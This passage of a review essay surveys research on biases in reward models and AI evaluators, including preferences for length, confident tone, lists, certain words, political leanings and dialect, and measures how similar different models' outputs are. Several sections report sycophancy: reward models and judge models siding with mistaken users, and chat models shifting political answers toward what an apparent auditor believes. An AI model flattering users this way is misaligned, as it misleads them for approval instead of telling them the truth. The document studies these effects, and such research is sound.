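Developers already train against some known preferences, and can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one reward model from 2023 and four recent ones. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a shorter and a longer right answer. The wrong answers and shorter right answers averaged under 185 words, and the longer right answers averaged 477. The 2023 model, built on a small network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the right answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

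This reversal shows that a preference about length can depend on when and how a developer built its evaluator. Two companies using evaluators of different generations could therefore push their models in opposite directions. All five reward models, however, preferred confident wording. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the researchers put an expression of doubt in front of the right answer.

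Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of nine others. This comparison removes the general familiarity involved in typicality bias and leaves something closer to one model's own style. The measure's correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. If several companies' evaluators favoured the style of the same existing model, the companies' new models would drift towards that style. However, some of the correlation may reflect quality, since an answer that is unusually probable under a stronger model may simply be better.

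The paper also tries editing the reward model directly. A reward model computes its score from a long list of numbers, h, that represents the request and the answer. The researchers averaged h over long answers and over short ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the numbers shift as answers get longer. They then removed that part of h:

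h_new = h − (p·h)p.

The edit needs no retraining. On a broad set of other requests, it reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that set fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for expressing doubt and, in some models, the effect of an answer's position in a list of options.

The method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. They also consider the sensitivity to model style too complex for such an edit. Developers could therefore remove some quirks with little effort once they know about them,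 but others are tied to information that the reward model needs to judge quality.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether style could outweigh quality. They took pairs of answers in which people had identified the better one, and used a language model to remove a feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They counted how many of an evaluator's correct verdicts became wrong. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of bias and 18 evaluators. Depending on the evaluator, attractive formatting overturned between 12% and 62% of correct verdicts, and added length between 11% and 74%.

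These pairs are not ties either, but a feature that can outweigh a real difference in quality would probably decide even more cases where the answers are equally good. Not every changed verdict is due to the feature, however. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most robust reward models, adding the features turned 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong verdicts correct. The net loss of 45 correct verdicts, out of about 3,000 verdicts in total, suggests that the features had only a small systematic effect on that model.

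### When the user asks for a particular style

A preference for formal or detailed answers would do less harm if evaluators dropped it when a user wanted something else. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set did the same task but differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation. For each answer, a language model rewrote the request so that this answer suited it best. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery went with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for a talk to teenagers.

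In this design, an evaluator with a fixed taste would rank the four answers in the same order whatever the user asked for. Its favourite would be right for one request in four, so it would score exactly 25% on picking the best answer and 50% on comparing pairs. The best of the 24 evaluators reached 49.27% on the first measure and 69.97% on the second. The first result is about a third of the way from the fixed-taste score of 25% to a perfect score.

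A low score could also come from random choices, but the paraphrases in the test help distinguish random choices from consistent preferences. Two language models trained with DPO, which Zhou and Li used as evaluators, picked the right answer only 30% to 31% of the time. But they ranked all four answers in the same order across three phrasings of a request in 56% to 59% of cases. Random rankings would agree less than 1% of the time, so these two evaluators have a nearly fixed taste in style. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, to rank all four answers at once, its ranking stayed the same across phrasings only 1.64% of the time. Such an unstable preference would add noise to training but could hardly produce a consistent style.

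Language models wrote both the requests and the answers in this test, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the sets by hand. The requests also specify what the user wants. When an ordinary request leaves the style open, the evaluator has no stated preference to follow, so any fixed preference of its own will determine its choice.

### Overused words

Readers first noticed the habits of language models in single words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 medical abstracts written before chatbots were common. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as typical of AI writing, 28 were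 more common in the Instruct model's text.

The Instruct model had been through both SFT and preference optimization, so this comparison cannot show which of them introduced the words. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings after removing careless ones. Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

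By the ratio rule, even a preference this slight would multiply the model's odds by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. But the experiment is only weak evidence that the preference exists. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the ratings as independent and gives a significant result. Their second analysis accounts for each person and each pair contributing many ratings. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.4% is compatible with no preference.

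"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the explanation badly. Raters chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" did in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which used 201 raters in India. Raters who had never seen AI text might have reacted differently, but the experiment can't show that.

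There is even less evidence on sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a rhetorical figure in which a writer gives one description and then corrects it for emphasis. The paper says training on human feedback is probably the decisive cause of the figure's overuse, but acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words. It compares human writing with the output of finished models and includes no base model.

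### Tastes that people share

Some of what the audits call bias may be what people want. Someone who votes for the friendlier of two equally accurate answers has not made an error. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, may win votes even when the information is no better. They add that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference, and that many such effects come from how people judge rather than from labelling mistakes.

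List formatting is the best case for this objection. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models chose the list in about nine pairs out of ten, and people did so about as often. These similar overall rates mostly explain why the models and people conflicted on only about 15% of pairs. If people choose the list 90% of the time, an evaluator that always chose the list, even for a condolence letter, would conflict with them on only 10% of pairs. The low conflict therefore does not show that the reward models can recognise when people would not want a list, and Zhou and Li's results suggest that evaluators often adapt poorly to what a request calls for. A model trained on these evaluators' scores could end up using lists everywhere, although most people would want prose some of the time.

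Raters and users may also have different tastes. Juzek and Ward point out that most complaints about words like "delve" came from the Global North, while many of the people rating answers live elsewhere. If raters in one place like a word that readers in another find grating, a reward model that favors the word has learned its raters' preference accurately, but many users will still dislike the result.

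### Evaluators with the same training data

The audits often tested the same or related reward models. The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues included four Skywork-trained reward models, and three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested came from the newer Skywork-V2 recipe. Of the seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench, three are Skywork models and another three come from a single project at the Allen Institute for AI. Two Skywork-V2 models appear in all three of JudgeBiasBench, RMGAP and the study by Fein and colleagues. When these audits find the same preference, they may be measuring the effects of one dataset several times.

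The best evidence that shared data produces shared quirks comes from an artificial test. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on Reddit discussions, using readers' votes as the preference labels. It then gave each model two copies of the same answer that differed only in their opening sentence, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." A reward model trained on legal advice preferred the copy that began "I am a woman." to the copy with no added sentence 98.8% of the time, and to the copy that began "I am a man." about 90% of the time. The quality of the advice can't explain these preferences, because the advice was identical.

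Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with several base models. Before training, each base model had its own preferences when asked which copy was better. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all favoured "woman" over "man", and their rankings of races became more alike. Reward models trained instead on a dataset of machine-written answers learned to prefer answers with no added sentence. The direction of the quirk therefore came mostly from the preference data. Real answers seldom begin with such a sentence, so the result is better evidence of how quirks spread between evaluators than of how assistants write.

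Zhou and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison with more realistic features. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong for three reward models. The first two were trained with the Skywork-V2 recipe but started from different language models. The third started from Llama 3.1, as one of the first two did, but the Allen Institute trained it with its own recipe.

| Feature added to the worse answer | Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 | Skywork-V2, from Llama 3.1 | Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 |
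|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.2 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Confident tone | 7.0 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Specific details | 7.8 | 7.9 | 18.9 |
| Agreement with the user | 10.5 | 13.7 | 19.8 |

The two Skywork models are much closer to each other than the two Llama models are, even though all three models were 80% to 83% accurate on the original pairs. The recipes differ in more than their data, however, and the percentages for each feature measure how strongly it sways an evaluator, not whether two evaluators would choose the same answer. Evaluators that share a recipe can also differ. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the three Skywork-V2 models sided with a mistaken user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time.

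Models from companies that collect their own preference data may still share preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested models from three competing companies as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that uses such a judge to score answers during training would pass the preference on to its next model.

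## Audits of the values and opinions that evaluators reward

An evaluator that favours agreement with the user pushes a model towards whatever each user already thinks. An evaluator may also favour one value, political position or dialect regardless of the user, and training on its scores would then push the model the same way in every conversation. Such preferences are harder to audit than a preference for bullet points, because researchers have to decide which opinions count as equally good.

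### When two opinions are equally acceptable

An equal average rating is less informative for opinions than for metaphors, because two groups with opposite preferences can produce it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on contested issues and how much they approved of AI replies to questions taken from Reddit posts about those issues. The table shows average approval across 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four kinds of reply by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

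| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two one-sided replies both average 0.61 across the two sides, but each side rated the reply it agreed with 0.27 higher than the other reply. An evaluator that gave both replies the same score would match the average but not the view of either side.

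Stray and colleagues propose a stricter standard for neutrality. A reply is neutral if no change could please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if, among all such replies, it has the most equal approval from the two sides. The reply with a paragraph for each side did best on this test for 60% of the issues. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the reply gave both sides instead of only theirs, and one participant wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider.

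Other standards are possible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three goals for models on such questions: presenting the spectrum of reasonable answers ("Overton pluralism"), adopting a particular perspective when steered to it ("steerable pluralism"), and matching the distribution of views in a population ("distributional pluralism"). An evaluator that serves Overton pluralism should score the two-sided reply above both one-sided ones. One that serves distributional pluralism should lead the model to give each view as often as people hold it. By the ratio rule, this requires a particular score gap for each question and each β. The same gap can therefore be a quirk by one standard and correct by another. Audits can still measure which views an evaluator favors and whether other evaluators favor the same ones.

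### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Exhaustive token search can show what a reward model values without anyone choosing the answers in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten openly available reward models each score every token in its own vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies, which include word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code, have about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores identifies each model's best and worst one-token answers with certainty, whereas a sample of answers could miss them.

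Two of the reward models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first at 3.36, with "LOVE" at 3.25. By the ratio rule, even this gap of 0.11 would triple a model's odds of answering "freedom" over "LOVE" at β = 0.1.

Reward models can disagree about the top of the list and still agree about much of the rest. The researchers also had the ten models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. Two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time (an average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.55), while a reward model and the voters did so about 65% of the time (0.29). The reward models ranked the voters' favourite, "Universe", 320th on average. The fourth link of the claim requires reward models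 to depart from human judgment in shared ways, as they did here. But the voters were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the disagreement between them and the models may not come from the models' quirks.

Most of the models gave higher scores to more common English words, a shared departure that resembles typicality bias. Positive words are common, which could explain this, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect was still statistically clear in eight of the ten models when the request was for the worst thing ever, in five for the "greatest thing", and in only two for the "best thing".

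The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been an accident of one request and two models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 54 versions of the request on ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers compared how the models ranked two groups of words from a list that psychologists had compiled. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the request was for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the request was for the worst thing.

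The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families of reward models overlap a great deal. In both families, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more words about relationships (communion) than about achievement (agency), but the difference was larger in the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

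### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can inherit values from the language model it was built from. Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words as ordinary language models. The split appeared in both the pretrained versions and the ones that Google and Meta had trained to follow instructions.

To see how long the inherited difference lasts, the researchers trained reward models from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training, but never closed. While it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words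 such as "families". When the researchers trained on samples of different sizes from a larger collection, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the difference.

That figure doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based one remained after 106,000 pairs. Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from the developer of the "LOVE" and "freedom" models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, and may have preserved its values too.

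These results seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, in which Reddit data mostly determined which opening sentences a reward model preferred, whatever its base model. This may be because preference data overrides the base model only on features the data covers well. Few pairs of ordinary answers differ mainly in whether they favour love or freedom.

If a company builds its evaluator and its assistant on the same base model, an inherited value affects training twice, through the reference model and through the scores. The formula for typicality bias then describes the outcome. For example, one company's base model might answer "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, while another company's does the reverse. If each evaluator inherits its base model's leaning with α/β = 4, the first company's trained model answers "love" 88% of the time and the second's only 12%. The chance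 that the two models give the same answer falls from 48% to 21%, even though each model has become more repetitive.

If the second company instead downloads an evaluator built on the first company's base model, its trained model answers "love" 77% of the time, and the two companies' models give the same answer 71% of the time. So evaluators built on different base models can make companies' assistants differ more, and a shared evaluator can make them more alike even if their base models lean in opposite directions.

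### Whose survey answers score highest

Single words reveal little about opinions on public questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Elle turned the scores for each question into percentages with the formula

P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / Σ exp(r(c)),

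where the sum runs over all the possible answers c. These are the percentages that the ratio rule would give at β = 1 if all the answers were equally likely at the start. Elle then compared them with the actual answers of 60 groups of Americans. When the possible answers form a scale, the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the total one has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of percentages into the other. Elle divided this distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so that 1 means a perfect match.

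The reward models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political views poorly. The order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. Agreement was stronger for political parties, at 0.83, and almost absent for citizenship, at 0.05.

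Reward models that score all opinions equally could also produce this result, so it is weaker evidence that evaluators share opinions than it appears. Suppose a reward model gives the same score to all four answers on a scale, so that each gets 25%. Its match with a group that splits 30–25–25–20 is 0.95, but its match with a group that splits 70–20–5–5 is only 0.65. Every such reward model would put the groups in the same order, with evenly divided groups at the top and united ones at the bottom. The poor match with groups at the political extremes fits that pattern. Comparing only which answer scored highest would avoid the problem, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

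Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding text that described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member of it, or gave a survey question and answer that identified it. All three kinds of text had small effects, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without them. Chat models seem to react much more to who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six chat models gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires by default but moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Questionnaires given to chat models may therefore be a poor way to measure evaluators' fixed leanings. But Elle's seven reward models date from 2023, and newer ones may respond better to such added text.

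### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested political positions more directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

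To test whether this left lean came from the tastes of human raters, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of base model and four collections of facts from which they had removed political content. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. The researchers also checked whether false and right-leaning statements shared turns of phrase. A simple model based only on short sequences of words showed a similar leaning on one of the four collections but not on the others, so the main cause remained unknown.

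The leaning also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements did especially well on climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation. The design depends on both statements in a pair being equally acceptable, but on a topic such as climate change one may be more accurate, and an evaluator trained to reward truth should prefer it.

Later studies of released models have found a similar leaning with similar exceptions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many of them and reports a mild to strong left lean in most leading models on highly polarised topics. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of the default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models more than conservatives did, by 0.06 to 0.12. For Grok, the difference was only 0.01. On school vouchers and legal protection for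 hate speech, most of the models' replies pleased conservatives more.

Evaluators are only one possible cause of the leaning in these finished models. The models may also have inherited it from their base models, but earlier work cited by Fulay and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. In that work, base models leaned right until later training moved them left.

### Gender and dialect

Two sentences that differ only in a pronoun are much closer to equally good than two political statements are. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used 240 pairs of sentences that mentioned an occupation and were identical except that one had a male pronoun and the other a female pronoun. Of the 16 dedicated reward models they tested, six favoured the male version, four favoured the female version, and six showed no clear preference. One Skywork model chose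 the male version 73% of the time, while the Eurus model chose the female version 65% of the time. Preferences this mixed don't push different companies' models in the same direction.

The same reward models agreed far more about gender and occupational stereotypes. In a test where a sentence could continue with a stereotype or its opposite, 12 of the 16 models clearly favoured the stereotype on gender, 12 did so on occupations, and none clearly favoured the opposite on either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven its opposite. Stereotyped sentences are probably more familiar, so typicality bias might explain the agreement on gender and occupations. However, the two continuations are not equally good, because many people would consider the stereotyped one worse.

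Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found even more agreement among evaluators in a test of dialect. They used rules to convert requests and answers from mainstream American English into African American Language (AAL), the variety of English associated with Black communities in the United States and Canada. All 17 evaluators gave the mainstream versions higher scores, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03, even when the request was in AAL. The evaluators were also less accurate at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average. A preference that 17 evaluators share would push models from many developers towards the same dialect.

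The results were much more mixed for texts written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly social media posts with human-written mainstream versions, six evaluators favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference. The automatic conversion may therefore partly explain the low scores. In an earlier study, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of the output from one step of the conversion at only about 3 out of 5. The posts are also an imperfect test, because the evaluators scored them without any accompanying request.

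Researchers also cannot assume that users would find replies in the two dialects equally good. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. An evaluator with the same preference would reflect what those users want, although other AAL speakers may want something else.

### Whether short answers predict the scoring of full replies

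Reward models learn mostly from full replies to requests, so a single word or an isolated statement is an unusual input, and small changes in presentation can alter its score. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text in the pronoun test, between 9% and 32% of choices changed in each of the five reward models they studied most closely. The Skywork model's preference for the male version dropped from 73% to 61%.

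A full reply can also avoid a choice that a one-word answer forces. Christian and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to answer in one word and used a search algorithm to look for longer answers with very high scores. Answers stressing that the question was subjective scored highly, whether the question asked for the best thing ever or the worst. If an evaluator scores "it depends" above both "love" and "freedom", its preference between those two may hardly affect a chat model's replies, although the model could then give everyone the same evasive answer.

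The 2026 study offers only thin evidence for its claim that longer answers show the same general patterns as single tokens. The search for the best two- and three-token answers used a single Gemma-based reward model, so it could not test whether the difference between Gemma and Llama also appears in longer answers. Many of the longer results were also ungrammatical strings that no assistant would send to a user.

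People's reactions to full political replies suggest that leanings carry over in a weaker form. In data from Stray and colleagues, the two sides' approval differed by 0.26 to 0.28 for the one-sided replies but by at most 0.12 for the models' default replies. Stray and colleagues have released all 1,600 replies with the ratings, so others could score them with several reward models to see whether these rank the same side's reply higher, and whether they rank the two-sided reply above both. Each reply has only about 19 ratings on average, split between the two sides, so comparing the scores with people's approval would require pooling many replies.

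## How alike the answers of released models are

Audits show which answers an evaluator would reward, but the last two links of the claim are about what models write. Researchers test those links by giving many models the same open-ended request and comparing the answers.

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as to write a motto or a product description, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. Their main results cover 25 of those models. The sampling settings left word choice largely random but excluded the least likely words at each step, which slightly reduces variety.

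A text-encoding model then turned every answer into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The embedding similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

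Answers from different models were nearly as similar. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, reached 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth, though models from one company may share much of their training.

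The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

### Why a similarity score needs a comparison group

For scale, Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they say this is not a matched baseline. A random pair might be a metaphor about time and a paragraph about oxygen, which share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two people answering the same prompt in English would score far higher, even if their ideas were completely different.

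Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by measuring how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. They used answers from 43 of the original models. To sort the answers by idea, they had a clustering algorithm group the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and had Claude Fable 5 read and group 100 answers to each of 15 prompts. With the algorithm's groups, answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. With Claude's groups, the median was 0.70, and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

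An invented example shows how this compresses the scale. Suppose two time metaphors with the same image have an average similarity of 0.85, and two with different images 0.70. A model that always writes about a river scores 0.85. A model that uses ten images equally often repeats an image in one pair out of ten, so it scores

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.715.

One model uses a single idea and the other uses ten, yet both score far above the 0.1 to 0.2 of unrelated texts. A model that wrote about the river 80% of the time, and chose a new image for each remaining answer, would score about 0.80. Whether that is narrow depends on what other writers would score. The model would be no more repetitive than a class of students whose metaphors also averaged 0.80, but far more repetitive than a class whose metaphors averaged 0.72.

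Part of the effect remains under the fairer comparison. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. This is 1.9 times the rate for answers with different ideas when they are sorted by the clustering method, and 3.1 times the rate when they are sorted by Claude. But the 61.2% comes from answers by the same model, so it is evidence of narrowing within a model. The embedding evidence for convergence across models is weaker, because the averages between models start at 0.71, which is about the level for answers with different ideas.

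The count of eight models also lacks a comparison, because nobody has measured the same count for 25 writers with their own styles. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the 25 models were completely interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one, the figure for fully distinct models.

Human answers to the same prompts would settle much of this, but they are hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts and discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

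Embedding similarity also depends on more than the ideas in the answers. In the reanalysis, it only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot in which an embedding measure rated the content of Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, as the most clearly different from the rest, mostly because of its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh limited every model to one word, Ernie was in the more conventional half of the models.

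### One dominant metaphor

Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of time metaphors based on a two-dimensional plot of the answers. Such a plot leaves out most of the differences between texts. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis, two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation.

Claude Fable 5 noted what time was compared to in 750 new metaphors collected from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant image and many rare ones.

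The models still don't look varied after this correction. A single image in 80% to 90% of answers is more concentrated than two balanced groups would be, and many of the rare images came from answers that listed options. Of the 37 images in the new data, 26 never appeared in an answer that offered just one metaphor. Of the 617 answers that offered just one, 85.1% used the river.

Answers about time are unusually alike, though. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request about eleven other topics, including love, silence, food and the Internet. Individual models repeated themselves most on time, and time was the third least varied topic when all the models' answers were pooled. When the answers were separately sorted by idea, the most common idea for each topic accounted for an average of 48% of the classifiable answers across the twelve topics. People might also favour the river when asked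 about time.

### Counting identical words

Parikh's census sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each. It counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Hundreds of trees would be correct, and oak is no better an answer than maple, so these requests come close to offering a choice among equally good answers.

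In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all the answers. Models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95% for a tool, and "rose" 92% for a flower. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of the total. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common, "honesty", made up 23%. When asked simply to pick a word, models said "serendipity" 46% of the time.

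The answers of the 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than those of the full set, so small or unusual models did not produce these favourites. The one-word limit did not produce them either. When Parikh asked for a tree without the limit, oak led 95% of the replies. Favourites did change in categories whose answers are names. Picasso was the favourite painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could use a full name.

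Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison.

The models' favourite answers are usually not the most common words. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828. The favourite was the most common English word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. This is evidence against the simplest version of typicality bias, in which the most common word becomes the favourite. It does not rule out the bias, because a base model's probability for a word depends on the request as well as on how common the word is.

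Models also differ in how conventional they are. Parikh scored each answer with the formula

s = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)],

where c is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores about 1 bit, and every further bit means that it is half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to have a distinct personality averaged 2.50, compared with 1.54 for those from the leading American companies. Much of this originality came from random sampling. Many of the unusual models gave far more ordinary answers when Parikh set them to choose their likeliest word.

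### Models compared with people

Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American undergraduates who were asked to list members of everyday categories in a study from around 2004. The study covered 20 of the census categories, and Parikh used the first item each student listed. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of the students listed oak first among trees. About 14% listed orange first among fruits, while models gave it in 3 of 828 answers.

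The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were the clearest exception. The United States was the first choice of 66% of the students, but it appeared in only two of the models' 820 answers, which were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. People can evidently give similar answers too when they have something in common, such as where they live.

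Because each model answered eight times and each person once, these figures reflect both how much each model repeats itself and how much the models agree with each other. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The leading answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models' votes were as concentrated as if split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. This is much better evidence of convergence than the embedding scores, although the people were listing as many items as they could, while the models were naming only one.

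Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 102 people with seven models from seven companies on tests of creativity. In one test, respondents list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In another, they write a chain of words in which each brings the next to mind. In a third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus their embedding similarity.

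| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

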